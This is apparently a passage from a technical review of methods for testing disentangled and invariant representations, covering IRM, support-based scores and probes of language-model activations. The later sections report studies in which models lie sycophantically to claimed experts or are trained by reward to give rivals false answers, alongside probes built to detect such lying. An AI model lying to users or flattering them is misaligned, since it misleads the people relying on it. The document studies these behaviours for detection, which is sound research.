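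T-MEX's results depend on the statistical test it uses. No valid test of conditional independence can detect every kind of dependence when the conditioning factors are continuous, so a mixed feature can pass. T-MEX also fails when some factors determine others. In the circuit, voltage can't vary once current and resistance are fixed, so no test can find that a voltage feature depends on voltage.

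### Checking which combinations of values occur

Wang and Jordan (2021), in *Desiderata for Representation Learning*, propose a score that needs no factor labels. It depends only on the support of the features (the set of values they can take), not on how often each value occurs.

Suppose two factors each range from 0 to 1, and a common cause makes them correlated but does not rule out any combination. The possible pairs of values fill a square, however strong the correlation. If each feature follows a different factor, the possible pairs of feature values fill a rectangle. If the features mix the factors, the shape is usually slanted, and some combinations of feature values never occur.

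The independence-of-support score (IOSS) measures the size of the gap. After rescaling each feature to run from 0 to 1, let S be the set of combinations that occur and let B be the full box of combinations that would be possible if each feature could vary freely. Then

IOSS = largest distance from any point in B to the nearest point in S

A score of 0 means that every combination occurs. For z₁ = g₁ + 0.5g₂ and z₂ = 0.5g₁ + g₂, S is a thin parallelogram along the diagonal of the square. The corners of the square farthest from S are 0.47 away from it, so the score is 0.47. Correlation between the factors doesn't change the score unless it makes some combinations impossible.

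When factors are strongly correlated, a sample may miss combinations of values that are possible but very rare. Suppose two factors correlated at 0.9 come from a pair of correlated normal distributions, each transformed so that its values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The chance that an example falls in the top tenth of one factor and the bottom tenth of the other is below one in 100 million. With 1,000 examples, perfect features would typically score about 0.4 instead of 0. A single faulty measurement can also lower the score by placing an example in an otherwise empty corner of the range, where one factor is high and the other is low.

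A low score doesn't prove that the features match the factors. If the factors are normally distributed, and so unbounded, even two features that each mix the factors equally can take every combination of values. For bounded factors, the construction in Locatello and colleagues' impossibility proof gives mixed features that still fill the whole square. Ruling out such mixed features requires assumptions about how the factors produce the data. A single feature also scores 0 automatically, even if it leaves out every factor but one.

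Conversely, perfect features get a poor score if some combinations of factors really are impossible, as with a printer that can't make red balls. The score is most useful as a warning when factor labels are unavailable and we have good reason to think that all combinations can occur. Roth and colleagues (2023) turned the same idea into a training method, one of the six that Almudévar and Ortega used for their encoders.

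### What to report

Anyone publishing one of these scores should include:

1. **A random-encoder baseline.** Run the whole scoring procedure on random features with the same number of features, factors and examples. Shifting the labels is a useful second baseline because it preserves the trained features.
2. **The sample size and the number of features.** Give the number of examples used to compute the score, which may be much smaller than the number used to train the encoder. If the models being compared differ in size, include a control with a matching number of features.
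3. **The correlations between factors.** List any combinations that never occur and any factors that determine others. In one of the speech datasets, each participant had a single stage of motor neurone disease (ALS), so a feature that recognised the speaker also predicted the stage. The new model predicted it with up to 86% accuracy when the same speakers appeared in training and testing. With new speakers, every model was between 27% and 34% accurate, no better than always guessing the most common stage.
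4. **More than one score.** Use at least one that detects mixing and one that detects missing information, and give the results for each factor. The speech researchers re-scored seven representations after changes such as adding label noise, correlating the factors or adding noise features. One version of their model ranked first in eight of ten tests on their main set of scores, but when they averaged over all the disentanglement scores it ranked sixth.

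## Testing invariance across environments without labelled factors

A hospital that knows only the clinic and the diagnosis for each retinal photograph can't compute the IRS or DCI, which require labelled factors. It can still compare the clinics. For a feature Z and a label Y, it can test whether the environments agree on:

- P(Z), the distribution of the feature
- P(Z | Y), the distribution of the feature within each class
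- P(Y | Z), the chance of each label given the feature

Any one of these can stay the same while the other two change. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, built a dataset that helps to show the differences. They took images of handwritten digits, gave the label 0 to the digits 0–4 and the label 1 to the digits 5–9, and then flipped a random 25% of the labels. They coloured each digit red or green so that red went with label 1 and green with label 0 in 80% of images in one training environment, 90% in the other, and only 10% in the test environment. The shape of the digit agrees with the label 75% of the time everywhere. If both labels are equally common, the percentages are:

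| | Training A | Training B | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images that are red | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Red images among those with label 1 | 80 | 90 | 10 |
| Label 1 among red images | 80 | 90 | 10 |
| Images of high digits (5–9) | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| High digits among images with label 1 | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| Label 1 among high digits | 75 | 75 | 75 |

### Comparing feature distributions

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures the distance between two distributions with a kernel k, a function that gives the similarity of two feature values. If Z and Z′ are independent draws from one environment, and W and W′ are independent draws from another, then

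MMD² = E[k(Z, Z′)] + E[k(W, W′)] − 2E[k(Z, W)]

A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, k(a, b) = exp(−(a − b)²/2), which gives the values 0 and 1 a similarity of 0.61. For the robot's shape feature in warehouses with 50% and 90% cubes, MMD² is 0.4² × 2(1 − 0.61), or about 0.13.

With a Gaussian kernel, the MMD is zero only if the distributions are identical. With the linear kernel, k(a, b) = ab, it compares only the means, so it would miss the difference if a feature were spread evenly between 0 and 1 in one environment and always 0.5 in the other.

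Another option is to train a classifier to guess the environment from the feature, then test it on new examples. If both environments have the same number of examples, chance accuracy is 50%. For the two warehouses, the best rule is to guess the second warehouse for cubes and the first for everything else, which is right 70% of the time. A classifier that is too simple, or has too few examples, can stay at chance even when the distributions differ. For either measure, an analyst can find the chance level by shuffling the environment labels and repeating the test.

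As the warehouse example shows, comparing P(Z) across environments wrongly flags a good feature when the base rate of the label changes. It also fails to detect bad features, such as colour in the digit images. Half the digits are red in every environment, so no classifier could use colour to tell training images from test images, even though the relationship between colour and label has reversed.

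### Comparing distributions within each class

The same two measures work within classes if the analyst computes them separately for each label. Among images with label 1, colour distinguishes training environment A from the test environment with 85% accuracy, but it distinguishes the two training environments from each other with only 55% accuracy. An analyst would need about 400 images for 55% to be two standard errors above chance.

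Splitting by class prevents false alarms from base rates when the label causes the feature, but it creates false alarms when the input determines the label and the mix of inputs changes. Suppose 80% of the digits in a new environment are high instead of 50%, and 25% of labels are still flipped. High digits then make up 92% of the images with label 1 instead of 75%, so the test flags shape as unstable. But a high digit still has label 1 in 75% of cases, so a classifier that uses shape needs no correction. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, in problems of this kind, almost any change in the mix of inputs makes the within-class test reject every informative feature that has a stable relation to the label.

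The test can also pass a feature that will mislead a classifier. For example, the colour of the robot's objects can pass when two warehouses use the same printer but stock different shares of cubes.

### Comparing predictions

To compare P(Y | Z), an analyst can train one predictor in each environment and another on the pooled data, then check how much better the separate predictors do. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data*, use this comparison to find which of a dataset's variables have a stable relation to an outcome. For each candidate set of variables, they multiply together the following ratio for every example:

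(probability of the actual label under the pooled predictor) / (its probability under that environment's own predictor)

If the relation is the same everywhere, all the ratios are 1. For colour in the two training environments, the pooled predictor gives red images an 85% chance of label 1, but the correct figure is 80% in one environment and 90% in the other. With 100 images from each environment, the product of the ratios is typically about 0.14, which is only weak evidence against colour. With 1,000 from each, it is about 2 in a billion.

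These figures assume that the analyst knows the true probabilities. In practice, predictors fitted separately to each environment will match their training data at least as well as a pooled predictor of the same type, even when the feature is perfectly stable. The comparison therefore has to use new examples or correct for the separate predictors' extra flexibility.

Comparing P(Y | Z) across environments can wrongly flag a feature as unstable when the label causes the feature. Suppose a retinal feature is present in 90% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones at every clinic. At a clinic where half the patients are ill, a patient with the feature has a 90% chance of being ill. At a clinic where 10% are ill, the chance is 50%. P(Z | Y) is the same at both clinics, so only the prediction needs adjusting, to account for the different rates of illness.

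Some useless features also pass this test. A constant feature passes whenever the label's base rate is the same in every environment. A feature whose values never overlap between environments always passes, because there is no shared value at which to compare the labels. Colour would also have passed if it had matched the label 80% of the time in both training environments, because no test can detect that a relation is unstable if it did not change in the data.

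### One classifier for every environment

Arjovsky and colleagues turned the stability of P(Y | Z) into a training method, invariant risk minimisation (IRM). A representation Φ meets their criterion if some classifier w that uses only Φ is the best possible one in every environment at once. Among the representations that meet it, IRM picks the one with the lowest total error:

minimise Σ over e of Rₑ(w∘Φ), where w must minimise Rₑ in every environment e

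Rₑ is the average loss in environment e, and w∘Φ is the predictor that applies w to the output of Φ.

Whether a feature counts as invariant depends on the loss. Under zero-one loss, which counts mistakes, the best rule based on colour is to predict 1 for red and 0 for green. Colour counts as invariant because this rule is best in both training environments, where it is right 80% and 90% of the time. In the test environment, the same rule is wrong 90% of the time.

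Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that a predictor gave to the actual label. To minimise it using colour, a predictor must give red images an 80% chance of label 1 in the first training environment and 90% in the second. If it gives 80% in the second, its average loss there is 0.362 instead of the minimum 0.325. Colour therefore fails the invariance test because no single classifier based on it is best in both environments, while shape passes because the correct probability is always 75%.

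For log loss and squared error, the criterion is equivalent to requiring that each feature value have the same average label in every environment where it occurs. With two classes, this is the same as requiring P(Y | Z) to match across those environments, but with a numerical label it is a weaker requirement, because the spread of labels around the average can still change.

### The gradient penalty

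Solving this problem directly is hard, because checking one representation means finding the best classifier in every environment. Arjovsky and colleagues replaced the constraint with a penalty, in four steps:

1. Add to the training loss a term that measures how far w is from the best classifier in each environment. The obvious measure is the distance between the two sets of weights. But if Φ shrinks an unstable feature towards zero without removing it, the best weight on that feature grows without limit to compensate. The penalty therefore jumps when the feature finally disappears, and gradient-based training can't follow it there.
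2. Measure the slope of the loss instead. If a small change in w would reduce the loss in some environment, w is not the best classifier there. For a linear classifier and squared error, this slope changes smoothly with Φ.
3. Fix w. Multiplying Φ by a number and dividing w by the same number leaves the predictions unchanged, so training could otherwise shrink the penalty without changing the predictor.
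4. Set w to the number 1. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that a single number is enough when both the representation and the classifier are linear. Φ then gives the prediction directly.

The resulting method, IRMv1, minimises

Σ over e of [ Rₑ(Φ) + λ · (slope of Rₑ(w·Φ) with respect to w, at w = 1)² ]

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The slope shows whether multiplying all the predictions by a number slightly above or below 1 would reduce the loss.

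For the digits, let the label y, shape s and colour c each be 1 or −1, and let the loss be half the squared error. For a prediction f, the slope is the average of f² minus the average of f·y. If f = 0.5s, both averages are 0.25 in every environment, so the penalty is zero. If f = 0.7c, the slope is 0.07 in training environment A and −0.07 in B, because the predictions are too far from zero in A and too close to zero in B. Without the penalty, the colour predictor has the lower total training loss, 0.51 against 0.75 for shape. Its squared slopes add up to 0.0098, so λ must exceed about 24 for the shape predictor to have the lower penalized loss.

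Arjovsky and colleagues trained small networks on the coloured digits. Ordinary training gave 87.4% accuracy in the training environments and 17.1% in the test environment, while IRMv1 gave 70.8% and 66.9%. A network trained only on grey images scored 73.0% in the test environment, close to the 75% maximum possible from shape alone. However, Arjovsky and colleagues chose the IRMv1 settings using results that included the test environment.

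### When the penalty accepts colour

Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, point out this advantage in their reply, and show that the penalty can be zero for a predictor that relies on colour. They reduce each image to two binary values, shape and colour, and consider predictions of the form f = w₁s + w₂c. Let a be the average of s·y, and let b be the average of c·y, which differs between environments. The slope is then

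w₁² + w₂² − a·w₁ + b·w₂ · (2a·w₁ − 1)

If w₁ = 1/(2a), the last bracket is zero, so b drops out and the slope no longer depends on how well colour matches the label. Choosing w₂ so that w₁² + w₂² = ½ then makes the slope zero in every environment. A nonzero w₂ satisfies this only if a² is greater than ½, which requires shape to disagree with the label less than 14.6% of the time (or more than 85.4%). In the original digits, shape disagrees with the label 25% of the time, so the problem doesn't arise there.

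In the paper's main example, shape matches the label 90% of the time. Colour matches it 80% of the time in one training environment and 75% in the other. The table gives half the squared error, and its last column is for an environment where colour matches the label 10% of the time.

| Predictor | Colour matches 80% | Colour matches 75% | Colour matches 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
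| Shape only | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Best with zero penalty | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

Raising λ makes the predictor rely more on colour, and adding environments doesn't help if colour disagrees with the label less than 28% of the time in every environment. All three predictors still give the same yes-or-no answers, because shape is the stronger signal in each, so relying more on colour harms only the confidence of the predictions.

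The results from trained networks partly matched the theory. With randomly drawn settings, IRMv1 clearly beat ordinary training on the original digits. On digits with the new percentages, the two did about equally well, whereas the theory predicts that IRMv1 will do worse.

Kamath and colleagues also object to the full criterion, because two features can both satisfy it and still differ in how useful they remain across environments. In their example, two features predict the label equally well on average, and both have a stable relation to it. IRM selects the one that varies more in the training environments because it has the lower training loss. In other environments that feature is almost always zero, and the predictor does no better than a constant. Requiring the whole joint distribution of feature and label to stay fixed would exclude that feature, but it would also exclude every feature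 whenever the label's base rate changes.

Sampling error is also a problem. When shape disagreed with the label exactly 25% of the time in all three training environments, the strict zero-slope rule selected shape. Kamath and colleagues then changed the disagreement rates by at most half a percentage point, as a finite sample might, and only a predictor that always outputs zero satisfied the rule. IRMv1 with a moderate λ tolerated the change, but Kamath and colleagues knew of no principled way to choose λ.

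Stability in the training environments also doesn't guarantee stability elsewhere. Shape might stay reliable in training while colour varies, then become unreliable in environments nobody has sampled. Kamath and colleagues prove that almost any two environments are enough for the full criterion if inputs and labels take finitely many values and the probabilities are an analytic (very smooth) function of some underlying setting. Their proof for the penalty needs infinitely many environments.

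### What later work repaired

*On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization* (2021) offers a good way to address the gap between the penalty and the criterion. A predictor is calibrated if, among the cases to which it gives a 70% chance, 70% turn out positive. The paper shows that calibration in every environment captures the invariances that the penalty misses.

In the failure above, for example, the zero-penalty predictor gives label 1 a 65% chance when shape indicates label 1 and colour indicates the other label. The correct figures are 69% and 75% in the two training environments, so a calibration check would reject the predictor before anyone tested it in a new environment. A predictor that always outputs the base rate is calibrated wherever that rate holds but isn't useful, so the check also needs an accuracy requirement.

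Other work changed the training method. *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) traces the failure to IRM's indirect way of imposing invariance, and proposes a complementary criterion that guarantees invariant predictors in linear problems with enough environments. *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (2023) instead estimates which directions in the data carry the stable features. It needs about d/k + 1 environments for k classes and d unstable dimensions, so two classes and 10 unstable dimensions would require about six.

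The test has a separate weakness when the stable features determine the label completely. If shape fixes the label, for example, a representation that contains both shape and colour also passes, since colour adds nothing once shape is known. *Domain Generalization* (2022), a survey, reports that an information bottleneck, which limits how much information the representation can carry, solves this. *Towards Understanding Variants of Invariant Risk Minimization through the Lens of Calibration* (2024) found that adding a bottleneck also improved calibration across environments. However, *What Is Missing in IRM Training and Evaluation?* (2023) cites evidence that many invariance methods still generalise poorly with large networks.

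### The invariance discrepancy

IRM trains a predictor, but an analyst may only want to know how far an existing feature is from being invariant. Patel (2026), in *What Environment Invariance Identifies*, defines a measure of this. For each environment, Patel represents the relation between a set of variables S and the label Y as an operator Cₑ, which turns a value of S into a description of the distribution of Y at that value. The invariance discrepancy adds up how far these operators are from their average, C̄:

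D(S) = Σ over e of ‖Cₑ − C̄‖²

The double bars stand for the Hilbert–Schmidt norm, which for a finite table is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. If S is colour and there are two labels, one simple choice of kernels makes each operator a table of the probability of label 1 for red and for green images. The entries are 0.8 and 0.2 in training environment A and 0.9 and 0.1 in B, so the averages are 0.85 and 0.15. Each of the four entries is 0.05 from its average, so D = 4 × 0.05² = 0.01. Including the test environment raises D to 0.76. If S is shape, D is zero with or without the test environment.

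With a linear kernel on Y, D compares only average labels, as IRM does, while a characteristic kernel such as the Gaussian makes it compare whole distributions. If a blood test predicts the same average glucose at two clinics but with more scatter at one, D is zero with the linear kernel and positive with the Gaussian. The size of D also depends on the kernels, so values computed with different kernels are not comparable.

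Patel then asks which sets of variables have a discrepancy of zero. Suppose insulin and food intake are the only direct causes of blood glucose, thirst is an effect of it, and shoe size is unrelated. If no clinic changes how insulin and food affect glucose, those two variables together pass the test. So do insulin, food and shoe size, because shoe size adds nothing once the other two are known. Patel proves that the sets that pass are exactly those that contain every direct cause and no effects, direct or indirect, provided that:

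- for every set that includes an effect, some difference between the environments changes its relation to the outcome; and
- the same holds for every set that leaves out a direct cause.

The direct causes are the smallest invariant set, but not the only one. In simulations with eight variables and 500 to 2,000 examples per run, Patel's test accepted the direct causes every time. It also accepted the direct causes plus an unrelated variable in 92% to 100% of cases.

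The weak point of this approach is the invariance test. Environments that differ a lot are informative, but their inputs may hardly overlap, and some tests then reject invariance even when the relation between inputs and outcome is unchanged. In a linear setting with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%, one natural design rejected the true causes 49% of the time, and another rejected them every time. Patel's chosen design had false-alarm rates between 6% and 9%, but it detected a wrongly included effect only 28% of the time, so passing it is weak evidence that a set of inputs is invariant.

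The theorem also assumes separate, named variables. If a network has mixed insulin and thirst into one number, an analyst can't drop thirst and keep insulin. D can still show that the mixed feature is unstable.

### A score based on averages

Tang and Liu (2024), in *CRIC*, propose a score for comparing representations that methods like IRM have learned. Let q(e, e′) be the result of learning the relation between feature and label in environment e′, applying it to the inputs of environment e, and averaging the predicted labels. Then q(e, e) is the average label in e, and the two should match if the relation is stable. CRIC divides the total squared mismatch by the same quantity for the raw input X:

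CRIC = Σ [q_Φ(e, e′) − q_Φ(e, e)]² / Σ [q_X(e, e′) − q_X(e, e)]²

The sums cover all pairs of environments. A score of 0 means no mismatch, and 1 means no improvement on the raw input. Tang and Liu reweight the examples from e′ to apply the relation to the inputs of e. They train a classifier to predict which environment an input came from. When the environments have equally many examples, the weight is p/(1 − p), where p is the classifier's probability that the input came from e.

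In data on US stocks, IRMv1 scored 0.17 on the training years and 0.36 on the test years (0 is perfect). A method that penalises differences in loss between environments scored 0.02 and 0.14. Tang and Liu acknowledge that a constant feature would also score 0, and advise reporting accuracy as well.

But errors in opposite directions cancel in an average. In the coloured digits, the relation learned in training environment B predicts label 1 with 90% probability for red images and 10% for green ones. Half the images in A are red, so the average prediction is 50%, which is correct for A. For colour, the numerator is therefore zero, and by the same symmetry so is the denominator, which leaves the score undefined.

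A more serious problem is that Tang and Liu estimate CRIC with a single predictor for all environments instead of learning the relation separately in each. With enough data, the reweighted average over examples from e′ must then equal the average over examples from e, whatever the representation. Any remaining mismatch is estimation error, and it shrinks with the predictions, so dividing every prediction by ten would divide the score by a hundred. The published scores are therefore poor evidence of invariance. A better test is to fit a separate predictor in each environment and compare them at each feature value.

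### Invariant features that are not causes

Arjovsky and colleagues argue that invariance is the main feature of causation. In their framework, a predictor that stays optimal under every valid intervention must use only the direct causes of the label. But real data cover only a few environments, and a feature can be perfectly invariant across them without being a cause.

The digits provide a counterexample. Arjovsky and colleagues start with the shape and flip a quarter of the resulting labels, so shape is a cause of the label. For the same kind of data, Kamath and colleagues describe drawing the label first, then generating a shape that matches it with a fixed probability. If that probability is 75% and both labels are equally common, the two procedures produce the same joint distribution of shape, colour and label in every environment. Shape therefore passes every test in this section under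 both procedures, even though it is an effect of the label in the second.

Interventions would distinguish the two cases. Replacing a low digit with a high one before the label is assigned would change the label's probabilities in the first process, whereas changing the digit in the second process would not affect the label. An environment where label 1 was more common could also help if the analyst knew that the change came from the label, because the chance of label 1 given a high digit would rise above 75% in the second process.

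Wu and colleagues avoid the issue by defining invariance without reference to causes. Their definition is enough for a hospital that only wants reliable predictions at clinics like those it has sampled, but not for a doctor who wants to know whether changing the feature would change the patient's health.

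## Testing whether language-model features hold in new domains

Researchers usually pick one property, such as whether a statement is true, and label examples of it in several kinds of text. They then train a probe to predict the property from a language model's internal activations. Most probes are linear, meaning they multiply each activation by a weight and add up the results. The weights define a direction in activation space, and that direction is a candidate feature. Testing the probe in a new domain shows whether the direction still separates true statements from false ones.

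### The transfer matrix

To test whether a feature holds in new domains, researchers train one probe in each domain and test every probe in every domain without retraining it. The results form a transfer matrix, with a row for each training domain and a column for each test domain. The diagonal entries, where the domains match, are measured on examples held out of training.

The usual metric is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the probability that the probe gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one, with ties counting as half. For example, if two true statements score 3 and 1 and two false ones score 2 and 0, the true statement scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. A value near 0 means the probe ranks almost every pair in the wrong order, so it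 still carries information about the property, but with the sign reversed.

The AUROC depends only on the ranking of the scores. If every score rises by 10 in a new domain, the AUROC stays the same, but a detector that keeps its old threshold may classify every statement as true.

A low diagonal entry means the probe detects the property poorly even in its own domain. If the diagonal entry is high but the rest of its row is low, the probe probably relies on something specific to its training domain. In *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), probes for whether a source's methodology was sound transferred well between most pairs of three domains, with a lowest score of 0.83 in one model and 0.58 in another. Probes for a second property, about the source's numbers, were mostly near chance outside their own domain. The exceptions involved a domain with distinctive digit formatting, which those probes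 may have picked up.

Superficial differences can also make transfer look worse than it is. *U-Space* (2026) moved linear probes between benchmarks, and their average AUROC fell from 0.754 to 0.616. When the paper controlled for response length, the average fell less, from 0.720 to 0.635.

Even perfect transfer can be misleading. In *Rift* (2026), a probe for lying scored 1.000 in all six transfers among geography, science and history. But all three domains used the same prompt template, so the probe may have recognised how the template phrased a request to lie. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) proposes comparing each score with a floor, the score that simple inputs such as the wording alone can achieve. Garg re-examined four influential studies of language models, including one on truth. Some of their claims held up, but the text itself largely explained the results behind others.

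### Probes for truth

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) tested truth probes in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on five types of statement: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. Another language model wrote about 1,200 statements for each of the first four types, half of them true. It made the false ones in several ways, such as adding "not", changing a number or substituting a wrong fact, so that no single wording would mark a statement as false.

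The researchers also built two datasets of lies. For sycophantic lying, they asked the model a science question, then asked it again as a user who claimed expertise and favoured a particular answer. They counted the second answer as a lie if the model switched from its own answer to the user's. For expectation-inverted lying, the prompt asked the model to pretend to be dishonest. A true statement then went against what the user expected, so the researchers counted it as the lie.

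All the probes scored above 0.95 in their own domain. Those trained on one of the five truth types also worked well on the other four. For example, a probe trained on definitional statements scored 0.99 on empirical ones. But these probes almost entirely failed to detect the two kinds of lying, scoring about 0.55. A probe trained on expectation-inverted lying scored about 0.28 on the five truth types.

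The labels may explain why the last score was so far below chance. In the expectation-inverted data, the honest examples are false statements, so a probe that relied entirely on literal truth would learn to classify false statements as honest and score near 0 on ordinary statements. The score of 0.28 suggests that the probe relied partly on literal truth.

Transfer also depends on which layer of the model the probe reads. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on plain statements such as "The city of Paris is in France." In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers, probes from layer 4 onwards were almost perfect on new plain statements, but those from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near 0 on negated statements such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia." By the middle layers, probes worked on both kinds of statement.

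A feature for whether the city belongs to the named country would behave like the early probes, matching the truth in every plain statement and reversing it in every negated one. Poulis and colleagues measured how much of the truth-related variance lay along a direction that reverses under negation and how much lay along a general direction that does not. At layer 7, the reversing direction accounted for about 38% and the general direction for about 10%. The shares were about equal at layer 12, and the general direction had the larger share after that. Someone who tested only layer 7 would conclude that the model has no general truth feature.

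Some low scores in this study come from the difficulty of the task. Probes trained on sums with two operations scored below 0.65 on sums with three, but probes trained on three operations also did poorly on their own task. By contrast, a probe trained to check counts over two cities scored 0.57 on counts over five, where a probe trained on five scored 0.82. Only the second case is clearly a failure of transfer. Longer statements were usually harder, so the effects of difficulty and failed transfer are difficult to separate.

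The prompt also affects the truth directions. When the researchers asked the model whether a statement was correct before presenting it, the directions for simple facts became almost perpendicular to those found without the question. Different wordings of the question gave similar directions. A truth probe therefore needs testing with the prompts it will be used with, even if the subject of the statements stays the same.

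### Why failed transfer does not rule out a shared feature

A probe uses whatever separates its training examples, which may be a mixture of a direction shared across domains and one local to the training domain. Suppose a true statement moves the activations by +1 along the shared direction and +3 along the local one, and a false statement moves them by −1 and −3. A probe based on the difference between the average true and average false activations gives the local direction three times as much weight as the shared one.

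Suppose that in a second domain, truth still shifts activations along the shared direction in the same way, but activations along the first domain's local direction vary for unrelated reasons, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 3. The probe's AUROC in the second domain is only 0.56, although a probe using only the shared direction would score 1 in both domains.

Ying and colleagues found that a single probe trained on all their domains performed well on all of them, including both kinds of lying. They then repeatedly trained a probe on all the domains and removed its direction from the activations. The first five directions each worked across domains. After removing the general directions, they could still train probes that worked in one domain and were near chance in the others, so the model's activations contain both general and domain-specific directions.

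A jointly trained probe can also work without a shared feature, by adding up several local ones. If each domain had its own truth direction that stayed inactive elsewhere, the sum would work in all of them. Ying and colleagues suggest that their general directions may be combinations of this kind. Testing the probe on a domain left out of the joint training would be a stricter check, because the probe could not have learned that domain's local direction.

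The obvious way to compare two probes is to measure the cosine of the angle between their directions, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. But activations vary a lot along some directions and hardly at all along others, where a probe's weights make little difference to its scores. Ying and colleagues therefore use the Mahalanobis cosine similarity, which takes this into account:

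cos_Σ(w, v) = wᵀΣv / √(wᵀΣw · vᵀΣv)

Here w and v are the weights of the two probes, and Σ is the covariance of the activations in the test domain. For example, the weights (1, 5) and (1, −5) have an ordinary cosine of −0.92. If the two activations are uncorrelated and have variances of 100 and 0.01, respectively, the Mahalanobis version is 0.995.

Across pairs of domains, this measure explained 98% of the variation in transfer scores, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. This is partly expected, because the formula gives the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. One probe was trained in the test domain and ranks its examples almost perfectly, so any probe that agrees with it will also do well. The measure also requires labels from the test domain to train that probe, so it can explain why another probe failed to transfer but can't predict failure in a domain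 without labels.

A drop in a probe's score can also mean that the new data contain less information. Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of several scientific studies, then probed them for the studies' total precision. In a new environment, the probe's R² fell from 0.64 to 0.40. But the best possible R² from the full input also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, while the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09. The probe's R² was 78% of the way from the floor to the best possible value in the original environment and 82% in the new one, so there was no sign that the representation had got worse.

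### Two labels that always agree

If two properties coincide in every training example, the training data can't show which one a probe has learned. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) demonstrates this with a game in which the prompt gives a language model a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model is supposed to tell an ally the bit and tell a rival the opposite value.

When the model talks to allies, the secret bit and the prescribed answer are always the same, so a probe trained on these conversations to find the bit is identical to one trained to find the prescribed answer. When the model talks to rivals, the two labels are opposites. Swapping the positive and negative examples turns every correctly ranked pair into a wrongly ranked one, so the probe's AUROCs for the bit and the prescribed answer must add up to 1.

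Jayabahu trained several models by rewarding them for playing the game. The table shows how well probes found the true bit in conversations with rivals.

| Model | False answers to rivals | Probe trained on allies only | Probe trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, first version | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, second version | 47% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
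| Mistral-7B | 54% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

The last column shows that the true bit was still linearly readable in the first two models, although the third column alone might suggest that the truth had been hidden or lost. The last two models gave rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, and their ally-trained probes mostly followed the truth, so the ambiguity doesn't always reverse the score.

The probes trained on both kinds of conversation had about twice as many examples, and Jayabahu didn't compare probes trained on equal numbers. The prompt also states the bit, so the probes may be reading a retained copy of it. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the models believed the bit or used it to choose an answer.

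Retraining a probe for each condition can create a similar confusion. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 14 different system prompts and retrained the probe on ally conversations for each one. The retrained probes scored between 0.080 and 1.000 on rival conversations. A probe trained only once, with a separate reference prompt, scored between 0.875 and 1.000 across all 14 prompts. For the prompt with the largest gap, the retrained probe scored 0.080 and the fixed probe scored 0.986, although both scored perfectly on new ally conversations.

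The remedy is to include training examples in which the two properties differ. This means adding negated sentences to the city statements and, for lying, varying the template, the speaker and the expected answer independently of the truth.

### Matching features learned without labels

Probes find only the properties that someone has chosen to label. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns features without labels, by rewriting each list of activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

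activations ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

The d's are the directions, b is a constant and most of the z's are zero for any one input. In the common TopK version, only the k largest z's stay above zero. To compare two domains, a researcher can:

1. Train one autoencoder on activations from each domain, at the same layer of the same model.
2. Scale every direction to length 1 and compute the cosine similarity of every pair across the two dictionaries.
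3. Find the one-to-one matching with the highest total similarity, for example with the Hungarian algorithm.
4. Count the pairs above a threshold, often 0.7.
5. Repeat the comparison with autoencoders trained on the same domain from different random seeds.

Suppose direction a₁ has similarities of 0.9 with b₁ and 0.75 with b₂, while a₂ has similarities of 0.8 and 0.1. Matching each direction to its most similar counterpart pairs both with b₁. One-to-one matching pairs a₁ with b₂ and a₂ with b₁, because 0.75 + 0.8 is more than 0.9 + 0.1. In practice the two rules may differ little. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) found that they gave almost the same set of matched features.

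Step 5 is essential because changing only the random seed can change many of the features. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) trained three autoencoders, each with 8,192 features, at each of three sparsity settings on Pythia-70m, a small language model. They called a feature stable if both of the other autoencoders had a direction with a similarity of at least 0.7 to it.

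| Features allowed per token (k) | Features that fired at least 100 times | Stable features |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 97.3% | 64.2% |
| 128 | 89.4% | 55.7% |
| 256 | 21.4% | 3.4% |

The test used 1.31 million tokens (words or pieces of words). Inactive features explain only part of the collapse at k = 256, since only about 16% of the active ones were stable. At the other two settings, matched features mostly fired on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90. When the researchers randomly rotated one dictionary, no pair reached 0.7, so chance can't explain the matches.

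Suppose autoencoders trained on legal and medical text shared 55% of their features. At k = 128, that would be close to the baseline overlap between seeds, so changing the domain would have had little effect beyond that of changing the seed. At k = 256, 55% would be far above the baseline. But Lim and colleagues trained all their autoencoders on the same data in the same order, which probably made the features easier to match. A fairer baseline for comparing two domains would come from splitting the text of one domain in half and training an autoencoder on each half with a different seed.

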